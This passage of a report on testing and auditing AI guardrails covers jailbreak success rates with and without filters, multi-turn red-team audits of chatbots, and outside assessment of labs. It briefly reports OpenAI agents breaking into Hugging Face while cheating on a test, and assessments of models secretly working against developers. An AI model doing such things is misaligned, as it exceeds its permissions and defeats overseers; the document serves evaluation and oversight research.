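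The gap between first and last place also depends on the model. Choosing Prompt Guard over GuardReasoner raises attack success by about three points with Llama 3, which the operator of a busy product might accept in exchange for speed, but by almost 19 points with Vicuna. SmoothLLM sends the model several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the answers, so nobody can test it without a model. It raises average attack success by about seven points when it protects Llama 3 and lowers it by 11 when it protects Vicuna.

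Part of these differences comes from the attacks, since six of the nine methods tailor their prompts to the model or adapt as they go. The clearest comparison uses 1,000 fixed jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. Llama Guard, as an input check, let through 56.3% of them in front of both models, as it must. It reduced attack success from 7.8% to 6.2% with Llama 3 and from 47.4% to 19.4% with Vicuna. The guardrail made the same decisions both times, but they prevented roughly 17 times as many harmful answers with Vicuna. (A later section gives the formula for such differences.)

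The pass-guardrail rate can make output checks look more effective than they are. For every output check in the two tables, it equals attack success, so it leaves out attacks the model refused. On the same 1,000 prompts, Llama 3 alone produced harmful answers to only 7.8%. Llama Guard's pass rate as an output check was 6.1%, so it missed about three-quarters of those harmful answers. That rate still looks excellent next to 56.3%, which helps explain how Llama Guard came second overall while lowering average attack success by barely a point.

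*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers seven underlying models and filters at both the input and the output. Its pass rate has a different problem, because it counts every attack that neither stage flags, including those the model refuses. For one attack on Llama 2, 57% of attempts passed both stages of OpenAI's moderation filter, although only 17% drew a harmful answer with no filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack method they tried can be detected by at least one filter. However, a product usually runs only one or two filters.

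### Swapping the guard and swapping the model

A good way to separate the guard's effect from the model's is to hold one fixed and change the other. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) did both with a research agent, a system that plans an investigation, searches the web and writes a report. The researchers put guards at four stages (the user's request, the plan, the sources and the finished report) and tested the agent on 828 harmful and harmless queries. In severe cases, a guard stops the process. Otherwise, it rewrites the problematic text and lets the work continue.

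With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model and no guards, the agent defended successfully in 32.4% of cases and wrongly refused 13.7%. The team then added the guards and changed only the model that ran them. The defence rate rose to 62.5% with GPT-5 as the guard, 53.7% with o4-mini and 53.6% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused 3.7% of harmless work, while the other two refused about 6%. For an agent built on o4-mini, GPT-5 is therefore the strongest guard, and o4-mini has little advantage over GPT-4o.

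When the team kept o4-mini as the guard and changed the underlying model, the gain in defence rate ranged from 10 points for GPT-5 to 21 points for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Wrongful refusals fell by roughly half or more for four of the five models and rose slightly for GPT-4o. Since a guardrail that only blocks requests cannot reduce refusals, these guards probably rewrite borderline requests into a form that the model accepts, an effect that only a test of the guard and model together can detect.

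Huang and colleagues also added the guards one at a time. The guard on the user's request accounted for about 13 of the 21 points gained with o4-mini, and the other three added between two and four points each. These figures depend on the order, because each later guard is measured only on what the earlier ones missed. The guard on the finished report might show a much larger gain if it ran alone, as it would in a four-arm test.

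Three guards and five underlying models make 15 pairs, and the experiment covered seven. It didn't include GPT-5 as both the guard and the underlying model, for example. The strongest guard might add as much to GPT-5 as it did to o4-mini, or much less if both detect the same harmful requests.

### Filters and model training on hosted platforms

Developers often rent a model and its filters together from a cloud platform. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three such platforms, all unnamed, using the same underlying model on each. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems. The team set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier tests. It ran the jailbreak prompts once with only the input filters on and once with only the output filters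 on.

The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts without any help, leaving 14 for the filters to deal with.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the input filter blocked, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmful answers after attacks got past the input filter | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers with only the output filter on | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |

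Platform 1's input filter looks poor on its own because it missed nearly half of the attacks, but the model refused most of those, and only five ended in a harmful answer. Platform 3's filter caught 49 more attacks and prevented those five answers, but it also blocked 131 harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions. Platform 2's filter did as well with only six false alarms, so it is the obvious choice with this model. Platform 1's filter would be a serious weakness with a much more compliant model.

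The output filters also look more effective once the model's refusals are set aside. They stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the 14 harmful answers, or between 57% and 93%, although these are small shares of the 123 attacks. Unit 42 concludes that model training is the first line of defence and that filters add a smaller but useful second one. That is right for these prompts, though 14 answers is a very small sample for comparing filters. The published counts also disagree in places, with platform 1's input misses given as both 58 and 51. All the tests took place before 10 March 2025, so the platforms have probably changed a lot.

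### Testing from outside

Unit 42 could switch the filters on and off, which an outsider testing a finished consumer product usually can't do. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against six categories of harm in a Canadian online-safety bill. A language model played a determined user who starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful goal over up to 20 turns, in English or French. A second model scored the answers. 145 of the 420 conversations (about 35%) ended with the product supplying the harmful content in full.

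For three of the products, the team tested both the consumer app and the API, the interface through which other companies build on the model. This comparison is a little like two arms of a four-arm test, because the API usually has fewer protections around the model. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded in 62% of conversations through the API and 38% in the app. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 62% through the API and 67% in the app. Attacks on Claude through the API succeeded in 2%. Meta AI had no public API, and attacks on its app succeeded in 5%.

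Steel and colleagues explain why they can't attribute ChatGPT's 24-point improvement to the app's guardrails. The API ran GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly ran a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and occasionally GPT-5.5. The improvement could come from filters, hidden instructions in the app, the different models or any combination of these. The API test doesn't cleanly isolate the model either, because a company can put filters there too, and the team reached the API through an intermediary that might route requests differently.

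An outside tester who receives a harmful answer knows that every check on its path failed, but not which checks were there. The tester also often can't tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model. Zhang and colleagues could tell because they ran their own guardrail and knew the exact text of its refusals. Even an outside tester who identified the source of every refusal would not know how the model would have answered without the filter.

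Meta AI was an exception, because its app visibly blocked 87% of conversations, but most of the blocks were responses to the innocent opening questions. The audit had no separate set of harmless requests, so it can't show how much ordinary use Meta AI blocks to achieve its low failure rate.

The audit still supports testing each new model. Google released a new version of Gemini Flash during the audit, and the team repeated all 60 API conversations with it. Overall attack success rose only from 58% to 62%, but successful attacks on self-harm topics fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and those seeking help with bullying a child rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These numbers are small, and identical tests sometimes gave different results, but changes this large are hard to attribute to chance. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would have missed them.

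### The cost of testing every pair

The strongest objection to system tests is how many runs they need. If no attack succeeds in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, a result often called the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so np is about −ln 0.05, or 3. A developer who wants evidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds would therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same rule to show that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take three billion runs.

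Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% thus takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Common test sets are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% with 520 prompts and 0.14% with 2,100 prompts, the largest set it reviews. If the true rate were 0.1%, a set of 313 prompts would still produce no failures 73% of the time.

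Even 3,000 runs may not be enough. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, well within the target, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs is still 78%. After one failure, the auditor needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 slight variations on ten prompts would prove much less. Repeating each prompt is still useful because models don't always give the same answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and three responses for 95%. But these repeats add to the cost without adding new prompts.

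Five guardrails, eight models and three versions of each model make 120 pairs. At 3,000 runs each, that is 360,000 runs, not counting tests on harmless requests. In the Canadian audit, ChatGPT API fees were $17 for 60 usable conversations, or about 28 cents each. At that rate, 360,000 runs would cost roughly $100,000. Short, single-question tests would be far cheaper, but people would still have to check a share of the verdicts. A large platform could easily afford this, but a small company that downloads a free guardrail could not. The results would also start to go out of date with the next model release.

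Supporters of system tests reply that nobody needs all 120 pairs at that precision. A developer runs only one pair, or a few, and can test those. An organisation that publishes results for many users can test a sample of pairs, choosing models that differ as much as possible in how readily they refuse. Testing 12 of the 120 pairs would take 36,000 runs. After that, only a change to the model, the guardrail or its settings calls for a new test.

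The retest can also be smaller, because finding out whether a change made things worse takes fewer runs than proving that failures are extremely rare. If 5% of attacks succeeded with the old model and 12% succeed with the new one, 400 runs on each will almost certainly reveal the difference, and the auditor already has the 400 from the old model. But a small retest can't renew a claim that fewer than 0.1% of attacks succeed. To keep making that claim, the developer needs another 3,000 runs with no successful attacks.

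The reply is convincing for a developer's own product. It is weaker for the 108 untested pairs, because auditors can learn about them from a sample only if results vary predictably between models. Retesting after a change also requires someone to notice the change. ChatGPT's app sometimes switched models in the middle of a conversation, which an outside auditor might easily miss and which only OpenAI could have announced in advance.

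## The case for auditing the developer, and who should do it

A guardrail can do well in both a component test and a system test and still protect poorly because of how the developer uses it. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of harmful requests, but the online shop runs it only on the website and not in the phone app, which carries a fifth of the requests. The shop has also set it to flag messages instead of blocking them, and staff act on only half of the flags in time to prevent harm. If harmful requests are split between the website and the app in the same way as other requests, the shop stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of them.

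Buying a guardrail that catches 99% would raise the figure only to about 40%, while acting on every flag in time would raise it to 72%. The true figure is probably below 36%, because attackers who notice that the app has no guardrail will use the app. Neither a test on stored texts nor a system test run only through the website would reveal these problems. To find them, an auditor has to examine the developer's settings, traffic routing and logs, as well as the people who read the alarms.

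Auditing the developer is especially attractive when the underlying model changes often, because test results apply only to the versions tested. An auditor who examines how the developer handled its last three model changes (who noticed, who retested, whether a bad result ever delayed a switch) learns something about how it will handle the next one, even if the next model doesn't exist yet.

A real system's behavior also depends heavily on how a company sets it up. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. This is OpenAI's own figure and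 doesn't concern an outside guardrail, but it suggests that a test result from one setup can be nearly useless for judging another.

Brundage and colleagues published a proposal in January 2026 that covers companies that train the most capable models. They use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part correctly and then drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole. One cause is configuration drift. A company can change its risk a lot without changing its main model, for example by swapping one safety classifier for another, relaxing a threshold, or changing which model handles some users' requests at certain times of day. Another cause is auditing the best-known product and missing an internal tool with weaker controls. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making.

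### The four assurance levels

An audit of a whole company could take a few weeks or years. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on a given audit. The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

AAL-1, limited assurance, is an audit of one system over a few weeks or, at most, a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, switch safety classifiers on and off, and read some internal documents. This is enough to find basic failures in the safeguards and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. But the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them and could easily miss a gap between the documents and what staff actually do. In the proposal's example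 of a conclusion at this level, the auditor reports that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence. The company provides samples of its logs, records of past incidents and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe). The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but it can't rule out problems in the parts the auditor did not sample or a long-running effort to hide something.

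AAL-3, high assurance, is a multi-year engagement in which the auditor may examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring runs throughout, and certificates lapse automatically when something material changes. At this level, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. The audit should uncover most concealment, though perhaps not if the company has tampered with the monitoring.

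AAL-4 (very high assurance) borrows from arms control verification and assumes that the company will cheat wherever it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, hardware supplies signed evidence of what ran, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. Even then, everyone could be deceived if the cryptography has an unknown flaw.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. With "very high uncertainty", they estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

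### What auditors need access to

The higher levels require deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to words. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and all the activations. Brundage and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model, including source code, training data, logs, documentation and the organisation's records.

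For a guardrail that reads text, outside-the-box access is probably the most useful. An auditor could learn why the shop's app has no guardrail from the routing rules, but would learn almost nothing about it from the underlying model's weights. The proposal's list of useful evidence includes request tickets, escalation threads, user complaints and walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. At the shop, an auditor could follow a flagged refund request from the guardrail to the employee who handles it, and might find that the alerts go to someone who left in March.

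Auditors need generous limits to test a model thoroughly, but special access can also spoil a test. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors can't properly test a platform's defences against abuse if the company treats them differently from ordinary customers. For that, auditors need normal accounts and legal protection for breaking the terms of use.

A company may also refuse access. The proposal accepts a refusal if the company has a good reason, but otherwise auditors should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. For example, if the shop will not show its alarm log, the auditor should not assume that staff read the alarms.

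### The levels applied to an outside guardrail

Brundage and colleagues don't apply their levels to outside guardrails. The shop doesn't train models, so it falls outside their proposal, and they write mainly about models with private weights, while many guard models are free downloads. Still, the levels extend fairly naturally to a developer like the shop:

| Level | What the auditor could examine | What would remain unknown |
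|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Current settings, the shop's account of which traffic the guardrail covers, tests with the guardrail on and off | Whether the account is accurate and the settings stay in place |
| AAL-2 | Samples of logs and alarms, records of past model changes, interviews with the staff who handle alarms | Problems outside the samples, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3 | A continuous record of every change to the model, guardrail and settings, with the right to question any of them | Tampering with the record |
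| AAL-4 | Signed hardware evidence of what ran, surprise inspections by several teams | Unknown flaws in the hardware or cryptography |

AAL-2 looks like the most sensible target because it is the first level at which the auditor checks what staff do. The checks can be simple. An auditor might pick 50 of the year's alarms at random and find out what happened to each. By the rule of three, if staff handled all 50 properly, the auditor could be 95% confident that they mishandled no more than about 6% of the year's alarms. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need to examine about 300 alarms.

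The higher levels are harder to apply to the shop than to a company like OpenAI. The shop can open its own records, but it can't give anyone white-box access to the underlying model it rents or to a classifier that a vendor hosts. An AAL-3 audit of the product would need the cooperation of at least three companies. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

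Cost is an even bigger obstacle. The estimate for the cheapest level is at least three times the roughly $100,000 in fees for testing all 120 pairs in the earlier example. Auditing a shop with one assistant should cost much less than auditing a frontier company, but small developers would still struggle to pay for months of expert work. It might make sense to audit the gateway operator in depth, since thousands of developers share it, and to check each developer's settings and alarms much more lightly.

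Auditing the developer does not make the other tests unnecessary either. A developer could retest after every model change, answer each alarm within a minute and keep perfect records while using a guardrail that misses half of all attacks. Brundage and colleagues describe how inspections of financial auditors have repeatedly raised concerns about box-checking that can miss larger problems. An auditor of guardrails could easily make the same mistake by checking that the developer ran a test but not whether the test was any good.

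### What present assessments lack

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that no one was yet doing frontier AI auditing as they define it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and they counted that review among the first audits to reach even AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They usually had a few weeks at most, sometimes only days, and a fraction of the staff and computing power that the developer had.

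Most assessments covered what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Far fewer covered safeguards, and the team knew of none that explicitly examined a company's safety culture. The team also found little outside work on whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat. Nearly all assessments were one-off and done under confidential contracts, so readers usually couldn't learn what the evaluator had requested but not received.

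Companies also updated models during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, or switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were busy. Such changes would also affect a system test of an outside guardrail, because an auditor who unknowingly tested two underlying models could attribute the difference between them to the guardrail.

The specialist nonprofits and government institutes also had too few people. The team estimated that together they had a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. That might be enough for limited audits of the leading developers, but it is far too few to audit every company that has built a guardrail into a product.

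### The White House accord

Since then, the largest US developers have agreed to some outside auditing. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House. It contained four commitments but no deadlines. In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

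| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

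The four original commitments were presumably the internal team, the auditor, the technical controls and the board review, since two of the five dated items concern the controls. All are voluntary, and the auditors' results have no due date. The companies also have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. If each company writes those standards itself, as "internal" suggests, an auditor may only confirm that the company meets very low standards. Brundage and colleagues anticipate this problem and want auditors to judge a company against the industry's best practices as well as its own claims.

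The accord could still matter for third-party guardrails. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all make guard models that other developers use, so an auditor could examine how Meta maintains Llama Guard or how it warns users about a fault. But nothing in the dated commitments requires this. Microsoft and Cloudflare, which run guardrails for many other companies, are not among the six signatories, and neither are the many smaller developers that install guardrails.

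### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has given more detail. On 16 November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will have access to OpenAI's internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links these agreements to its commitments under the accord. It is unclear whether any of the four counts as the external auditor due by the end of December.

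Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, has the broadest task. It will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can use training records, monitoring systems and unreleased models, and can talk to researchers.

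METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's engagement looks much like contract work, and it does seem the least like an audit of the four.

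OpenAI and the assessors do not mention any control supplied by another organisation in their descriptions of these scopes. METR's assessment of the monitors would come closest to an audit of guardrails, but those monitors are OpenAI's own. An assessor who examined only the developer's own controls could miss a fault introduced by an outside supplier. ITPro, for example, has named Irregular, an AI testing firm, as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

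In length and access, the Transluce pilot resembles AAL-1 and Apollo's work is closer to AAL-2, but each covers only a few claims about OpenAI. Thezvi mainly complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what supporters of developer audits most want to know. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not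 on the approved list.

OpenAI also has some control over who does the work and what the public learns. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises it for approving members of the assessors' teams and choosing which staff they may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest in the matter.) Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a first-hand account of the terms, partly confirms this. OpenAI approves the embedded staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

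The same terms contain real protections. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers will know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than most earlier assessments offered. Similar terms would be useful in an audit of the shop, because the most informative finding might be that the developer declined to show its alarm log.

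### Who pays the auditor

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. In most audits in other industries, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, they may lean towards favourable findings, consciously or not, and the audit can become a formality. A fixed fee doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract.

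Their main cautionary example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen therefore audited work it had helped design, and a harsh audit could have cost it the consulting income as well.

The proposal lists several other sources of money:

- insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk and so want accurate findings
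- a pool of funds that a regulator administers
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors
- a levy on the whole industry, which an industry body or an independent organisation would collect
- some combination of these

Brundage and colleagues don't choose between them because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. A levy on users looks promising for outside guardrails. If 10,000 developers use the same gateway and each pays $100 a year, they can fund a $1 million audit of it, and no single payment matters much to the auditor.

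An auditor can report unflattering results even when the organization it audits pays it directly. NCMEC selected the company that audited its hash list, and the auditor still reported 59 wrong or doubtful entries. But that audit checked every entry against a legal definition, which left little room for leniency. An auditor who has to judge whether a shop's alarm handling is "adequate" has far more room to be lenient, so it matters more who pays.

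An unpaid evaluator isn't necessarily independent either, because it usually needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model. The company may also influence what the evaluator publishes. METR (2026) states in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which was also unpaid, but that METR approved the final text. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for a security flaw, since early disclosure could help attackers, but an auditor should set the deadline in advance so that the company can't delay publication indefinitely.

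### Anthropic, Accenture and the open letter

The sharpest dispute over payment concerns Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, which Anthropic published on 18 September 2026, announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of model safeguards. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. "Model safeguards" could include an outside supplier's controls, but the announcement doesn't mention any.

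Accenture and Anthropic were already commercial partners, and have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. On the day of the evaluation announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

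Accenture appears to meet the first condition, and there is no sign that its pay depends on what it finds. The problem is the joint business group, because Accenture's evaluators could hurt sales that another part of the company is trying to make if they report a serious fault in Claude. A common safeguard in financial auditing would not detect this conflict. Financial auditors often have to avoid earning more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client, but a company as large as Accenture could be well under that limit with Anthropic, while a small nonprofit with the same contract would be far over it.

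Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments deploy AI in many industries, and it wants evaluators who know how organisations use models in practice. It also argues that embedded evaluation is new, with no agreed standards for access or reporting and no settled way to fund it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that Anthropic believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic conceded this in the same announcement.

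The argument from urgency has some force, because a pooled fund could take years to set up and models are changing now. But it only explains why Anthropic is paying, not why it chose a business partner. Accenture's practical experience of deployment is a better reason, especially for third-party guardrails, since many of the failures happen in a customer's settings and not in the model. Even so, Anthropic could have hired a consulting company with which it had no joint business group, or limited Accenture to advice and had someone else make the final judgement.

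Using several evaluators would also reduce the risk. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic plans to work with others. It has been in talks with METR about work that METR would fund itself. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field has so few experts that almost every qualified evaluator will have some such tie. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction, and that all such ties should be made public.

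### Laboratories and vendors that test guardrails

Commercial laboratories that test guardrail products face similar questions. SecureIQLab says it pays for its own test of AI firewalls, which would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. A buyer would still want to know how the laboratory earns the money back, such as whether the vendors it tests also pay it for consulting or for the right to advertise their scores.

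F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper, which is less concerning than paying for a verdict on their own products. Knowles also quotes Microsoft describing the paper's guidance as "vendor-agnostic". But Microsoft sells guardrails that a laboratory might test this way, so it has an interest in what the tests cover. The paper also argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests. That may well be true, but the claim helps companies that sell guardrails. NSS Labs could address the concern by publishing how much each supporter contributed and which parts of the method each supporter influenced.

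A vendor that sells both guardrails and tests of guardrails has a more direct conflict, because it can profit from a rival's bad result and can produce one without falsifying anything. Suppose its guardrail and a rival's each miss 100 of the same 1,000 attacks, but mostly different ones. If the vendor builds its test from 500 of these attacks, including 20 that its own guardrail misses and 80 that the rival's misses, it can report miss rates of 4% and 16% for two equally good products.

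Palo Alto Networks, whose Unit 42 team compared the three hosted platforms, is a mild example. Unit 42 didn't name the platforms, which limits the commercial damage to any one of them but also prevents buyers from checking the results. It did publish counts that make one platform's input filter look excellent, and a company would be unlikely to invent that finding to sell a replacement.

Vendors often know the attacks better than anyone else, so excluding them from testing entirely would waste that knowledge. They could contribute attacks to a shared collection, and an organisation that sells no guardrails could draw the test items from it at random. A developer that can't wait for such a collection can at least ask a vendor for every attack it tried, including those that got past the vendor's own product.

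## Whether test scores hold on inputs the guardrail has not seen

If a guardrail caught 90% of harmful texts in a test, the developer expects it to catch about 90% of the harmful texts that users send. If the score doesn't hold on new text even with the same underlying model, it is of little use for predicting how the guardrail will perform with a new model. One common reason scores don't hold is leakage, where test items end up in a guardrail's training data and a high score partly reflects memorization.

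### A fall from 91% to 34%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten free guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error on 145 prompts is about eight points, so chance cannot explain the difference. Overall accuracy was still high because nine in ten prompts were public. With equal numbers of public and new prompts, it would have been about 62%.

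| Guard | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Young argues that buyers should choose guards mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts, which favours Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and the small Llama Guard. This is poor advice, because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. The accuracy of a guard that flagged everything would therefore rise from 62% to 93%. The two guards Young's advice favours also wrongly flagged, or failed to classify, about a third of the harmless prompts.

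The mix has the opposite effect on a guard that rarely flags anything, because it exaggerates the drop. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell 26 points, but if it passed the ten harmless new prompts, its catch rate on harmful prompts would have fallen only from about 22% to 19%, which is low on both the old and new prompts. On the same assumption, Qwen3Guard's catch rate would have fallen from 91% to 29%, so it did get much worse at catching harmful prompts.

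In the same test, Nvidia's Nemotron guard and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B sometimes replied to the prompt as a chat assistant would instead of giving a verdict, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses respectively. Young worries that the guard itself then becomes a source of harmful text. In most products the user never sees the guard's raw output, so the more likely danger is that software treats an unreadable verdict as "safe". An auditor can check how the software handles unreadable verdicts in a few minutes.

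### Leakage, difficulty or bad labels

Young suspects leakage but concedes that the study can't prove it, because the new prompts may have been harder. Most of them put a request in a respectable setting, such as academic research or a company's security review, while many of the public prompts ask for something plainly harmful. Across all the guards, the error rate on prompts with a business setting was 97%.

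The public prompts also give some support to the rival explanation. One public collection consists of jailbreaks that people shared online in 2022 and 2023, long before most of these guards came out, yet the guards got 57% of them wrong on average. Being public evidently doesn't make a prompt easy for every guard, although Qwen3Guard in particular may have been trained on these jailbreaks.

The labels are a problem too. One of the supposed attacks in Young's published examples is a customer who missed a 30-day return deadline because of a grandmother's death and asks for a refund anyway. The online shop would want its assistant to answer that message, even if the answer is no. Another example asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The paper's counts imply that both were labeled "refuse". Its annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that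 only shows that they applied the same policy, which may differ from the one the vendors trained their guards on.

But wrong labels can't explain the whole fall. Qwen3Guard flagged roughly 39 of the 135 new prompts labelled harmful. If it was still catching 90% of harmful prompts, only about 43 of the 135 could be harmful, and the other 92 labels would have to be wrong. Labels in the published examples are wrong far less often than that.

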